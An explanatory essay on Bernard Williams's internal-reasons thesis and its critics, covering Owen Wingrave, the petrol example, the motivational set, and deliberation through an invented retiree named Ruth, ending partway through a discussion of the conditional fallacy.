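# Internal Reasons: Williams's Argument and Its Critics

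## What it means to have a reason for action

Philosophers disagree over whether a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person cares about. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British moral philosopher, held that they do. He thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from the desires, loyalties and projects they already have could lead them to do it. He called reasons of this kind internal and doubted that there were any others. His opponents think that some reasons, especially moral ones, apply to people regardless of what they want.

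Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, took his main example from Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", in which a young man preparing for a career in the army decides at the last moment against it. All his male ancestors were soldiers, and his family tells him that family pride requires him to become one too. His grandfather calls him outrageous names, and the family cuts off his money. Owen hates everything about military life, and all his desires lead in another direction. Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to join the army. He also supposes that they would not take this back if they learned that no amount of clear thinking, starting from what Owen cares about, would ever bring him to enlist.

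The family can support their claim by pointing out that Owen's ancestors served and that his refusal shames his relatives. Owen can grant all of this and still deny that it counts in favour of his enlisting, and it is hard to see what further fact about the Wingraves would settle whether the family is right.

In James's story, when Owen's tutor tells the aunt how independent-minded the boy is, she takes it as proof that he is a Wingrave and a soldier, as if she expected him to change his mind. Someone who thinks this way is partly guessing at Owen's hidden motives. Williams leaves this guess out of his example, so the family's claim can't depend on it.

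### Reasons that favour an act and reasons that move someone

The word "reason" has two uses, and only one of them is at issue between Owen and his family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them with the example of a Chancellor, or finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce childhood obesity is a normative reason for introducing it, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing so. If the Chancellor is corrupt and introduces the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, his profits are her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acted, but they don't count in favour of the tax as a policy for a Chancellor. For an honest Chancellor, the reduction in obesity could be both a normative and a motivating reason.

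The Wingraves know that Owen has no motivating reason to enlist, since he is not enlisting. They claim that he has a normative one. Williams and his critics also argue about normative reasons, and "reason" on its own has that sense throughout their dispute.

A person can also have a reason to do something without being required to do it, since, as Williams points out, he may have other and stronger reasons not to. So the family could be right that Owen has a reason to join the army even if, overall, he ought to stay out of it. This makes Williams's position more radical than it first sounds. If Owen is as Williams describes him, the family tradition gives him no reason at all to join, not even a weak one that his hatred of war outweighs.

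### The internal and the external reading

Williams starts from sentences like "A has a reason to φ", using A for a person and φ for any verb of action, and distinguishes two ways to read them. On the internal reading, the sentence implies, very roughly, that A has some motive which φ-ing would serve or further, and if A has no such motive, the sentence is false. On the external reading, the absence of such a motive does not make the sentence false. The variant "there is a reason for A to φ" suggests the external reading more strongly, but Williams thinks that either wording can be read either way.

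Williams (1995) later made "some motive" more precise in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, where he says that A has a reason to φ only if A could reach the conclusion to φ by a sound deliberative route from the motivations A already has. Those motivations make up the agent's motivational set, or S, which includes loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. A sound deliberative route is a course of reasoning and imagining, free of relevant false belief, that leads from S to a motive for the action. An internal reason is one that an agent has only because such a route exists. External reasons, if there are any, are reasons that an agent has whether or not such a route exists. Reasons internalism is the view that all reasons for action are internal, and reasons externalism is the view that at least one is external.

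An external claim can also be about someone who already wants to act, because the two readings differ in what the speaker is committed to. If Owen had a cousin who longed for a commission, the family might tell the cousin too that there is a reason for him to join the army, and mean it externally, so that they would still say it if he lost his enthusiasm.

An external reason does not have to be a moral one. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is an "ought" that binds people regardless of what they want, and Kant took it to be a demand of morality. The Wingraves' claim is also meant to hold regardless of what Owen wants, but they are appealing to family honour. Williams therefore separates the question of external reasons from that of the categorical imperative. He also does so because he thinks it unclear how "there is a reason for A to do this" relates to "A ought to do this".

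Many ordinary reasons fit the internal reading. In *Reasons internalism*, Lord and Plunkett (2017) borrow an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Ronnie loves dancing, Bradley hates it, and both are invited to a party where there will be dancing. The dancing seems to be a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they like different things. If some reasons depend on the agent's psychology in this way, it would be simpler if they all did.

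Other cases seem to conflict with the theory. If a stranger needs help and you could easily give it, you seem to have a reason to help, however you feel about strangers. And a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass does not seem to have a reason to do so merely because he wants to. The second case is a weaker objection to Williams because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* stresses, he officially claims only that having a reason requires a suitable motive, not that every motive provides a reason. The same entry, however, finds signs that he privately held something stronger. The stranger's case is the one he has to answer, since you seem to have a reason to help but may have no suitable motive.

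Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that Williams was explaining what has to be so for a statement about someone's reasons to be true. T. M. Scanlon and others instead read internalism as a rule about what people should count as a reason. One objection rests on this misunderstanding. A woman who stops her car to help an injured cyclist is thinking about the cyclist, and if internalism told her to infer from her own sympathies that she should stop, it would describe moral thought poorly and give rather unattractive advice. Williams's notes of 2001 are good evidence for Queloz's reading. There Williams denies that a person who thinks "that is a reason for me" should really be thinking "that is a reason for me in virtue of my S". Having the relevant item in one's S just is being disposed to have the simpler thought and to act on it. Queloz compares this to the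 way the eyes make a visual field possible without appearing in it.

### Two doctrines with one name

Much confusion comes from using the label "internalism" for different views. Judgment internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated, at least a little, to do it. Reasons internalism is about which reasons exist, and it applies even to people who have never made a judgment about their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), its entry on internal and external reasons, takes from Stephen Darwall the terms "existence internalism" for the family of views that includes Williams's and "judgment internalism" for the other. It also warns that some writers use "reasons internalism" for a third view, that if an act is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it. That view is more clearly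 called moral rationalism.

The test case for judgment internalism is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who makes moral judgments and remains utterly indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, judgment internalism is false. Reasons internalism would be unaffected, since it implies only that she has no reason to do what she judges she ought to do if no sound deliberative route leads to it from her subjective motivational set (S). A reasons externalist can also accept judgment internalism. She can hold that a stranger's need is a reason for everyone to help, and that anyone who sincerely accepts that he has this reason will feel some motivation to act on it.

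The two internalisms may even conflict. Lord and Plunkett set out an argument that starts from the idea that judging that someone has a reason to act involves endorsing the action, and so being moved in some way oneself. But if reasons internalism is true, a judgment about another person's reasons is a judgment about that person's psychology, and it is unclear why a fact about what would move Owen should move his aunt or win her approval. The argument has some force for judgments about other people, but much less for judgments about oneself, because the motives being judged are then one's own. Judgment internalism as defined above covers only a person's judgments about what she herself ought to do, so a reasons internalist can accept it without accepting the broader claim about endorsement.

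### The Humean theory of motivation

Another related doctrine is the Humean theory of motivation, the view that belief alone never moves anyone to act and that a desire is always needed. It is named after David Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held it.

In James's story, Owen read a lot about the campaigns of Hannibal, Marlborough and Napoleon four or five years before he refused the army, and he felt a wave of disgust at the misery of war. Everyone can agree that by the time he refuses, he has a strong aversion to the army. May (2012) notes in *Moral judgment and motivation* that opponents of the Humean theory often accept that desires precede normal action. The dispute is over whether a desire must always precede the normative belief as well. A Humean will say that the reading could turn Owen against war only because he already cared about suffering, or about something else that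 war destroys, while an anti-Humean will say that his new belief that war is wrong could have produced the aversion by itself.

The dispute over the Humean theory of motivation is about how human minds work. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, observes that motivation is a causal process, that we can presumably learn about causes only from experience, and that nobody has yet confirmed the Humean theory in that way. If someone did, we would know what it takes to get a person to join the army. But reasons internalism is a claim about what counts in favour of an action, and we would not yet know whether three centuries of military ancestors count in favour of joining.

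A philosopher can therefore hold either view without the other. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, holds that reasons must be able to motivate rational people, and that reason can motivate them without a desire. Finlay explains how her view can still count as reasons internalism. If S includes everything in an agent that can lead to action, it includes the bare capacity to be moved by practical reasoning, and reasons that depend on this capacity are internal. Williams wrote that he had no basic disagreement with her on this point.

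Someone can also hold the opposite combination, accepting the Humean theory and rejecting reasons internalism. An uncle of Owen Wingrave's might believe that no belief ever moves anyone without a desire, and conclude that lectures about the ancestors will be useless unless Owen comes to want something new. He can still consistently insist that the ancestors give Owen a reason to enlist, and regard the missing desire as Owen's failing. He only has to say that reasons usually motivate people through desires that some people have and others lack.

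The two views often appear together because they combine easily. If we add to the Humean theory the premise that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, it seems to follow that nobody has a reason without a corresponding desire. Commentators disagree about whether Williams argued this way.

### The papers

Williams wrote *Internal and external reasons* for the British Thyssen Philosophy Group's meetings on rationality in the 1970s. According to Queloz, it was a response to a paper by Martin Hollis on how desire relates to reason, which may be why Williams refers so often to desires when he had a wider range of motives in mind. The paper was published in 1979 and reprinted in 1981, without the references to Hollis, in his collection *Moral Luck*. (Most people date it to 1980, an error that Finlay traces to a note in that collection.) *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of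 Blame* followed in 1989 and was included in another of his collections in 1995. That same year, he replied to John McDowell and other critics in a volume of essays on his work. His last notes on the subject appeared in 2001, as a postscript to the original paper in Millgram's anthology *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*. McDowell had complained that philosophers discussed the 1979 paper too little. *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter in a book on Williams, describes this as hard to believe and suggests that the paper has drawn more responses, from more distinguished philosophers, than anything else he wrote.

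### What is at stake

When we tell a man that he should not rob banks, we usually mean that he has a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Williams uses this case to show why his thesis that all reasons are internal troubles people. If the thesis is true, and the robber really cares about nothing that he would protect by leaving banks alone, then what we tell him is false. Such a robber would be rare, since nearly everyone wants some affection or respect from others, and sound deliberation might lead from that desire to honesty. But whether he has a reason not to rob banks would still depend on what he cares about.

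On Williams's view, we can still call such a man cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be much better if he were different. We can also stop him. But we cannot say that he is being irrational, or that he is overlooking a reason he had all along.

Most readers will probably side with Owen against his family and with the bank clerk against the robber. Internalism treats Owen and the robber alike if neither has a motive from which sound deliberation could start. An externalist can distinguish them, but must then explain why the claim about the robber is true and the Wingraves' claim about Owen is false, when both claims are made in the same words and the same sense.

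## The motivational set and the reasons it yields

If people's reasons depend on what they care about, the simplest theory is that a person has a reason to do whatever would get him something he wants. More exactly, A has a reason to φ if and only if A has some desire that φ-ing would serve. Some philosophers attribute this model to David Hume, but Williams thought Hume's own views were more complex, so in *Internal and external reasons* he called it the sub-Humean model. He also thought the model was too simple, and he revised it step by step, stating along the way four propositions that he took to be true of internal reasons.

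Williams kept the idea that an agent's internal reasons depend on the agent's motivational set, or S. His first proposition is that a statement ascribing an internal reason to someone is false if that person's S lacks a suitable element. If Ronnie stopped loving dancing, the dancing would no longer be a reason for him to go to the party, unless it served something else he cared about, such as pleasing a friend who wanted a partner.

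The sub-Humean model also implies that every desire gives rise to a reason. Williams rejected this because some desires rest on a mistake. He set aside regrettable, imprudent or deviant desires as a different matter.

### Gin and petrol

A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Does he have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it?

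The sub-Humean model gives no clear answer, because we can state it in two ways. If a reason requires a desire that the act would in fact serve, the man has no reason to drink the petrol, since it will not satisfy his desire for gin. If a reason requires only a desire that he believes the act will serve, he does have a reason. Williams saw something in favour of each answer. It is very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has. But if he does drink it, his desire and belief explain why, in exactly the way they would have if the bottle had contained gin. Williams took this seriously because he thought that if there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act on them, and those reasons must then figure in correct explanations of what people do. Someone impressed by this point might rule that the man has a reason to drink the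 petrol.

Williams thought this would be a mistake, because internal reasons would then be useful only for explaining behaviour, and philosophers would look for some other kind of reason to connect with being rational. He wanted an internal reason to be something a person could correctly ascribe to himself after deliberating. So the man with the bottle has a motivating reason to drink but no normative one.

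The second proposition generalises from this case. An element of S gives a person no reason to act if it exists only because of a false belief, or if he is wrong to believe that the act would satisfy it. The petrol case illustrates both conditions, depending on how we describe what the man wants. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, he has that desire only because he takes the contents for gin. If he wants to drink gin, his desire does not depend on a false belief, but he is wrong to think that drinking from this bottle would satisfy it. Either way, he has no reason to drink the petrol. When he learns the truth, he will lose the desire for the contents of the bottle but may keep the desire for gin, which gives him a reason to try another bottle.

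If he drinks, he is acting rationally given what he believes, but he has a fact wrong.

It is harder to say whether he has a reason to sniff the bottle first. He seems to have one, since he presumably wants to stay alive. But with full information, he would already know that the bottle contains petrol and would have nothing left to check. A theory on which our reasons are whatever would move us if we knew everything would therefore miss this reason. Williams can allow for it if a sound deliberative route only has to avoid relevant false beliefs, not include every relevant truth. The man can then reason correctly that bottles do not always contain what they seem to, and that sniffing this one takes little effort.

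### Unknown reasons

It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons, which is Williams's third proposition. The man with the bottle believes that he has an internal reason when he has none. People can also have internal reasons without knowing it, because they are unaware of either some fact or their own motives.

Williams thought that a fact a person doesn't know gives him a reason to act only if its relevance is fairly close and immediate. A man asleep in a burning house has a reason to get out. But if a collector on another continent would pay a fortune for the chair in his attic, we might say only that he would have a reason to sell it if he knew. Williams did not try to say exactly where the line falls, but he suspected that it depends on when a person's ignorance helps to explain what he does.

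An unconscious desire can cause behaviour without giving any reason for it. For a motive to give a reason for an act, Williams required the two to be rationally related. Roughly, the act has to be a possible answer to a question that someone with that motive could deliberate about. A man might wash his hands forty times a day because of guilt he doesn't recognise. The guilt explains the washing but gives him no reason to wash, because washing does nothing to repair what he did and is related to the guilt only symbolically. The guilt may give him a reason to apologise, even though he is unaware of that reason.

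The fourth proposition is that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating. On the sub-Humean model, they could discover only which acts lead to what they want, but Williams allowed deliberation to do much more, including adding elements to S and removing them.

### What belongs to S

Williams was willing to use "desire" as a formal term for everything in S, but he warned that the word makes it easy to forget how varied S is. S includes loyalties, projects, habits of feeling and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. Owen Wingrave's disgust at war belongs to his S even if he doesn't want to get anything in particular.

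S does not have to be selfish either. Williams hoped that people would have projects that benefit others, and he thought that these give internal reasons just as selfish projects do. Queloz points out that projects also need not be self-centred. A Romantic composer may want a great opera to exist only if he is the one who writes it, whereas someone who wants a famine to end may not mind who ends it.

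Williams showed what this allows in his remarks on free riders at the end of the 1979 paper. Each member of a group wants some shared good but would rather leave the work of providing it to the others. A purely selfish member has a reason to help only if his contribution might decide whether enough people help. A member with a sense of fairness can instead reason that somebody has to do the work, that there is no reason to excuse anyone in particular, and that everybody should therefore do it. Williams denied that it is irrational to have a sense of fairness. But he also denied that we can generally show a purely selfish person to be irrational for lacking one, and remarked that irrationality is not usually what is wrong with such people.

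### The unwanted medicine

A person seems to have a reason to get what he needs simply because he needs it. Internalism could agree if S included needs as well as desires and loyalties. Anyone who needed a medicine would then have a reason to take it, whatever his attitude to his health.

Williams held that a person can need something without having an internal reason to pursue it. He imagined a patient who has no interest in the medicine he needs. This lack of interest does not result from any false belief, and no deliberation from the patient's other motives would lead him to want the medicine. Williams thought we have to say that this patient has no reason, in the internal sense, to take it.

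Williams stressed that these assumptions are strong and that we would rarely think we knew them to be true. If the patient refuses because he thinks the drug doesn't work, he has a false belief. If he hopes to see his daughter grow up, he has a motive that leads to the medicine, even if he has never made the connection. When we tell a patient that he has a reason to take it, though he persuasively denies caring about his health, we may still be speaking in the internal sense, because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well. We are making an external claim only if we abandon that suspicion and still insist that he has a reason.

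This probably accounts for most of what people say to real patients. The risk is that anyone who wants to ascribe a reason can also ascribe a hidden motive to go with it, as Owen's aunt did when she took his independence as proof that he was a soldier. Suspecting a hidden motive is more reasonable in the patient's case, because almost everyone wants to be well or wants something that illness would prevent. But many people will think that the patient has a reason to take his medicine even if he is exactly as Williams described him. Derek Parfit later made the same objection using the example of people who are indifferent to their own future agony.

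### A necessary condition

Queloz reports that Williams came to prefer a formulation from 2001, on which A has a reason for φ-ing only if some sound deliberative route leads to it from A's motivational set (S). In 1995, Williams had written of a conclusion that A could reach, which might suggest that slow or easily flustered people have fewer reasons than quick, calm people. The later wording avoids this suggestion because a route can exist even if A would never manage to follow it.

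The words "only if" make Williams's formulation a necessary condition for having a reason, not a sufficient one. It drops the sub-Humean model's further claim that every desire gives a reason for whatever would serve it.

Odd desires do not refute Williams's claim that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a route to it from his motives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud. Suppose that he doesn't want it for a plant or a bet and can't name anything good about having it. Most of us would say that he has no reason to get one. But he isn't a counterexample to Williams, because he has a motive without a reason, and a counterexample would have to be someone with a reason and no route to it from any of his motives. A patient who doesn't want his medicine might be such a person.

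Williams thought his condition was probably sufficient as well, but treated this as a separate question and never defended it at length. Other statements of internalism commit their supporters to more. Asarnow, in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describes internalists as holding that facts about a person's reasons are facts about which acts would promote that person's goals and values, perhaps in a slightly idealised form. On this view, a person has a reason to do something whenever it would promote those goals and values, and only then. An internalist of this sort has to say either that the man has a reason to get his mud or that he would lose the desire if we idealised him a little.

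A necessary condition also leaves open why reasons and motives go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons distinguishes the view that we have reasons because we have certain motives from the view that we have, or would have, the motives because we have the reasons. The Humean theory of reasons, as the entry calls it, holds that every reason has its source in a desire. Someone could accept the 2001 formulation and reject that theory by arguing that people who deliberate soundly come to be moved by reasons they already had. Williams plainly thought that we have reasons because we have motives, but the formulation does not establish this, so he needs an argument for it.

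The desire for mud still raises an indirect problem for Williams. If it gives no reason because having mud is not good in any way, then what is good about a thing helps determine whether anyone has a reason to get it. An externalist will ask why it could not sometimes determine this by itself.

### What kind of claim it is

A blog post, *Are "Internal Reasons" Normative?* (2015), turns this question into a dilemma. An internal reason might be a consideration that counts in favour of an act and also meets a condition about the agent's motives. But then the idea of counting in favour makes sense without the condition, and considerations that simply count in favour are external reasons. Alternatively, an internal reason might involve nothing more than the condition about motives. Then "A has a reason to φ" is just a complicated description of A's psychology, without implying that anything favours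 φ-ing, and the claim that we have reasons to do only what serves our desires becomes true by definition.

One commenter replies that Williams gave a necessary condition and never offered to analyse what a reason is, so he is not committed to either option. The post's author answers that there must still be something more to a reason than this condition, and that we could then isolate it. That doesn't follow, because counting in favour might always be relative to someone's motives, just as a chess move is good only relative to a particular game. Williams would then have to rely on the word "sound" to explain how the relation differs from a mere fact about psychology. The same commenter quotes Williams's 1995 remark that ascriptions of reasons have normative force because they go beyond what a person is already disposed to do, and play a part in discussing what people should become disposed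 to do.

Interpreters also disagree about what Williams was trying to do. Scanlon takes internalism as a rule about what people should count as a reason. He wrote in 1998 that Williams seemed to offer "a substantive, normative thesis about what reasons we have". Queloz lists Parfit and several others who read Williams the same way.

One of Queloz's examples against such a rule is someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration. He does not need the premise that he desires equality, and if he added it he would have misunderstood his own belief, which is that people deserve consideration whatever he wants. Williams also criticised what he called moral self-indulgence, in which a person acts from the thought of his own generosity instead of the thought of what someone needs. Williams is therefore unlikely to have recommended that we consult our motives before we help.

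Queloz instead connects internalism with what Williams called the ethnographic stance. An anthropologist living among strangers can learn to think as they do and see why an act makes sense to them, without making their reasons her own. We can also take this stance towards ourselves. When I ask whether to give to famine relief, I think about how bad the famine is and whether I have a duty to help. When I step back and ask how the famine comes to be a reason for me, I will mention my S in my answer. Queloz places internalism in this second, detached kind of reflection.

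This leaves a worry that people who accept such an explanation will lose confidence in their values, which now seem to depend on motives they merely happen to have. According to Queloz, Williams came to feel this worry and answered it in his later work. *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) contains a partly imaginary history in which people who start from very basic motives come to value truth for its own sake. In this history, truth could serve those motives only if people valued it for more than its usefulness. Someone who understands this may trust her reasons to be truthful more than before. Williams did not expect every moral idea to survive such an explanation.

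Queloz's reading fits the later writings well, and it explains how a person can accept internalism without constantly examining her own desires. But on this reading, internalism still bears on the dispute about what reasons people have. If the condition is necessary for the truth of statements about reasons, then a doctor who tells Williams's patient that he has a reason to take his medicine says something false. That is a conclusion about the patient's reasons, even if Williams reached it by asking what such statements mean.

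In 2001 Williams addressed speakers like the doctor, in a passage that another commenter quotes beneath *Are "Internal Reasons" Normative?*. He granted that people say "A has a reason to" when the internalist condition is not met. Unless they are mistaken, he thought, they mean something else, for instance that we have a reason to want A to do it. This explanation fits the Wingraves, who have their own reasons for wanting a soldier in the family, but it fits the doctor less well because she would probably insist that she was talking about the patient's reasons, not her own.

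Baize (2012), in *Bernard Williams's Internalism*, tries to avoid the conflict by distinguishing the reasons there are from the reasons an agent has. There may be a reason to go up the Sears Tower for the view, but he argues that a man too terrified of heights to go up does not have that reason, because he can't act on it. Baize takes Williams to be talking only about the reasons an agent has. It could then be true both that there is a reason to take the medicine, as the doctor says, and that the patient does not have it, as Williams says. Externalists could accept internalism without giving anything up. Baize admits that many readers will find this compatibility implausible, and that some might call the resulting thesis trivial. His reading is also hard to reconcile with the 1979 paper, in which Williams allowed that "there is a reason for A to φ" can have the internal meaning too, and concluded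 that the only real claims about reasons for action are internal ones.

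## What sound deliberation can add to a person's motives and take away

Williams ties people's reasons to sound deliberation, so what counts as deliberation helps determine which reasons they have. We can think of it as a process that starts with the agent's beliefs and the motives in S and ends with a changed S. If very little counts as deliberation, people have few reasons beyond those their present desires give them. If anything that changes a person's mind counts, Owen's family could give him a reason to enlist by wearing him down.

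In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams named several ways in which deliberation can change S, and an invented example shows what each of them does. Ruth is a bus driver who will retire next month. Her S, cut down to six items, contains the wishes:

- to spend a month with her brother in Lisbon
- to avoid flying
- to see her daughter every week
- to live by the sea
- to be useful after she retires
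- to keep two shifts a week at the depot

### Ruth's retirement

Ruth first thinks about how to get to Lisbon. Williams, following the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, denied that merely discovering a means to an end is practical reasoning. Ruth can learn that planes and trains both go to Lisbon and be no closer to a decision. She reasons practically when she concludes that she has a reason to take the train because it would be the most pleasant way to go. It would be the most pleasant because she wants to avoid flying, which is another item on her list.

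Her S is now: Lisbon, no flying, daughter, sea, being useful, shifts, *taking the train*.

Ruth wants to spend a month in Lisbon, but this conflicts with seeing her daughter every week. Her daughter will be abroad for work in May, so Ruth can go then without giving up either aim. Williams mentions this kind of ordering in time as one way to combine the things a person wants.

Her S is now: Lisbon, no flying, daughter, sea, being useful, shifts, taking the train, *going in May*.

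Ruth can't resolve the conflict over the sea by scheduling, because the nearest coast is three hours from her daughter's house. She has to ask whether living by the sea or being near her daughter matters more to her, and she decides that being near her daughter does. Williams stressed that she can do this without supposing that both options provide amounts of some one thing, such as happiness. She still wants to live by the sea, and may still have a reason to move there, though she has a stronger reason to stay.

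Her S is now: Lisbon, no flying, daughter *(ahead of the sea)*, sea, being useful, shifts, taking the train, going in May.

Being useful is too vague an aim to act on. Ruth needs what Williams called a constitutive solution; his example was deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. She decides to drive patients to their hospital appointments. Driving them would itself be a way of being useful, rather than a means of becoming useful later.

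Her S is now: Lisbon, no flying, daughter (ahead of the sea), sea, being useful, shifts, taking the train, going in May, *driving patients*.

Ruth wants the shifts at the depot only because she believes they will increase her pension. When she finds out that her pension is already as high as it can go, she loses the desire, just as the man with the bottle loses his desire for its contents when he learns that they are petrol.

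Her S is now: Lisbon, no flying, daughter (ahead of the sea), sea, being useful, taking the train, going in May, driving patients.

Finally, she uses her imagination. She has only seen the coast in August, and when she pictures it in November, with the cafés shut and nobody to talk to, she no longer wants to live there. She also pictures her brother alone in his flat again after her month in Lisbon, and finds that she wants him to move back home.

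Her S is now: Lisbon, no flying, daughter, being useful, taking the train, going in May, driving patients, *her brother's return*.

Her new wish for her brother is not a means to anything on the original list. If a friend had told her at the start that she had a reason to look for a flat for him, she might have been puzzled, but the friend could have been right.

### Drugs, threats and speeches

Ruth's motives could change without any deliberation. A drug in her tea might make her long to go back to work full time. Years of hearing her colleagues mock idle pensioners might do the same, even if she never considered whether they had a point. She could then deliberate from her new motive, but this would not show that she had a reason to go back to work before she acquired it, because no reasoning led to it from her old motives.

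Threats are different because they work through deliberation. Owen's family cut off his money, and if he needs it, he may reason soundly that he had better enlist. The family would then have given him a new reason by changing his situation, but they would not have shown that his ancestors' military service was a reason, which is what they claimed.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Williams imagined Owen's family moving him with rhetoric until he wanted to enlist and believed he had a reason to. He thought this would not help anyone who believes in external reasons, because they want Owen to change his mind by thinking about the matter correctly. But Williams also accepted that persuasion can help someone imagine an outcome properly. If Ruth's daughter asks her to picture the seafront in November, she is helping Ruth deliberate. If she cries until Ruth gives up the idea, she probably isn't,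 and much of what families say to each other falls somewhere between these two cases.

We could ask whether a speech works by drawing attention to true and relevant facts, and whether its effect would last if the listener understood how it worked. The description of November would probably pass this test. But a recruiting officer might describe the comradeship of army life accurately and still persuade people mainly because a band is playing behind him, and a recruit who learned this might not care. Williams offered no such test. He wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thought that a good theory of practical reasoning should preserve this unclarity.

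### Different routes from the same motives

Even when a change of mind clearly counts as deliberation, the same S can lead to different results. Ruth imagined the shut cafés and no longer wanted to live by the sea. She could instead have imagined the empty beach after a storm, loved it, and wanted to live there more than ever. Both pictures are accurate and depend on no false belief. Weighing can also have different results, because without a common measure her S may not determine in advance how she will rank her daughter and the sea.

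For Ruth to have a reason to move, Williams's 2001 formulation requires only that there be a sound route to moving. The storm provides one, and the shut cafés do not remove it. This is consistent, because a person can have reasons on both sides, but it makes reasons rather easy to come by. Since Williams stated only a necessary condition, an internalist could also require, for instance, that most sound routes lead to the act.

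Philosophers also disagree about which routes are sound. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, compares three accounts. Gilbert Harman thinks deliberation should make a person's beliefs and desires as unified and coherent as possible. Williams requires factual correctness and vivid imagination but not coherence, and Michael Smith adds coherence to Williams's account but leaves out imagination. Suppose Ruth will drive any patient except those from one street, can give no reason for the exception, and still refuses after picturing these patients vividly. On Smith's account, she would drop the exception if she deliberated soundly, but on Williams's she may have made no mistake.

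Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now treats imagination as part of coherence. If Ruth is disposed to be pleased when she imagines her brother living nearby, coherence requires her also to be disposed to do what she believes would bring him there. This explains how imagination can correct a desire and not merely cause one, but it doesn't settle whether she should imagine the cafés or the storm. In 1994 Smith claimed that all ideal deliberators would end up with the same desires. That would solve the problem, but he now regards that line of argument as a dead end.

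### Reasons to reason well

An internalist who chooses one of these accounts must explain why it is the right one. Lillehammer argues that no internalist can do this without giving up internalism. He asks whether what counts as sound deliberation for a person depends on that person's present desires. He does not rely on the intuition that robbers or patients have external reasons, because it would not persuade people who don't share it.

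Suppose that it does. Following the principles that she wants to follow isn't enough for Ruth to deliberate soundly, because she might want to follow the principle of acting only on false beliefs. Nobody could apply that principle, since applying it takes true beliefs about which beliefs are false. Thinking in a way that gets her what she wants isn't enough either, because she might do that by misreading a timetable and catching a better train. Lillehammer also thinks that defining sound deliberation this way leads back to the sub-Humean model. Defining it as whatever she would approve of after deliberating soundly is circular.

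Suppose instead that soundness does not depend on Ruth's desires. Deliberating is something people do, so if she has reasons to deliberate in one way and not another, whatever she wants, she has external reasons for action, which internalists deny. Lillehammer also considers the reply that these are only reasons for belief. He answers that working out what to believe is something people do as well, and that on the internalist's own view some people might have no reason to do it. He thinks we can't tell whether external reasons exist until someone explains what makes deliberation sound.

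An internalist can answer that a standard is not the same as a reason to meet it. There is a correct way to add up a column of figures, but it doesn't follow that everyone has a reason to add it up. Similarly, there can be a sound route from Ruth's motives to taking the train even if she has no reason to think about trains. Lillehammer concedes that his argument does not work against an internalist who imagines the agent's false beliefs removed, because the agent does not do the removing. But the agent doesn't have to carry out the deliberation in Williams's condition either, because the route only has to exist.

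This reply seems right, but Lillehammer could ask why the result of sound reasoning should matter to someone who has no reason to reason soundly. Williams suggested an answer in his 1995 paper, where he said that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right. An opponent can then ask whether deliberating rationally might also involve moral or prudential concerns. Internalists usually say no. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons explains, they can regard rationality as a procedural virtue, which consists in reasoning well from whatever one cares about and requires no particular desire.

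Internalists still have to decide how much to demand of a rational person. Bedke (2010), in *Rationalist restrictions and external reasons*, considers the principle that there is a reason for someone to act only if the act is rationally accessible from that person's actual motives. He argues that internalists can use this principle against external reasons on only one conception of rationality, and that the principle is extremely implausible on that conception. On other conceptions, he thinks, the principle can be true but rules out no external reasons. If he is right, internalists need more than a coherent definition of "sound" deliberation.

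### The angry squash player

Some people have reasons precisely because they are not fully rational or informed. The man with the bottle, for example, has a reason to sniff it only because he doesn't know what it contains. This is a problem for what philosophers call the example model, on which a person has a reason to do what a fully rational and informed version of him would be moved to do in his place.

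Shope (1978) named this kind of mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*. He found it mostly in theories of knowledge, but also in ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good". A theory of reasons commits the conditional fallacy if it explains a person's reasons by what would move him under certain conditions, when he has some of those reasons only because the conditions do not hold.

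The standard example comes from Gary Watson, and Smith adapted it. A man loses a game of squash so humiliatingly that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. If he crosses the court to shake hands, he won't be able to stop himself, so he has a reason to leave the court. His calm, rational self would be in no danger of hitting anyone and would go over to shake hands. The example model therefore wrongly implies that the angry man has a reason to cross the court and no reason to leave it.

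Williams's own formulation may avoid this result. Even a furious man can notice that he is furious, remember that he doesn't want to injure anyone, and conclude that he had better leave. This reasoning starts from his actual S, and he can follow it without calming down first. Williams raised the same kind of objection against John McDowell, who had linked a person's reasons to what would move someone fully virtuous. Williams pointed out that people who fall short of virtue have some reasons that a fully virtuous person would not.

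Other examples are harder for him because the person would lose the reason by recognising it. *Reasons and Practical Possibility* (Robertson 2019) discusses two. Elijah Millgram's character Archie is so insensitive that he would upset the mourners at a funeral, which seems to be a reason for him to stay away. He can't see this, and if he could, he would be sensitive enough to go without upsetting anyone. Mark Schroeder's Nate loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. If his friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him, he has a reason to go in, but he loses it if anyone tells him about it, because that spoils the surprise.

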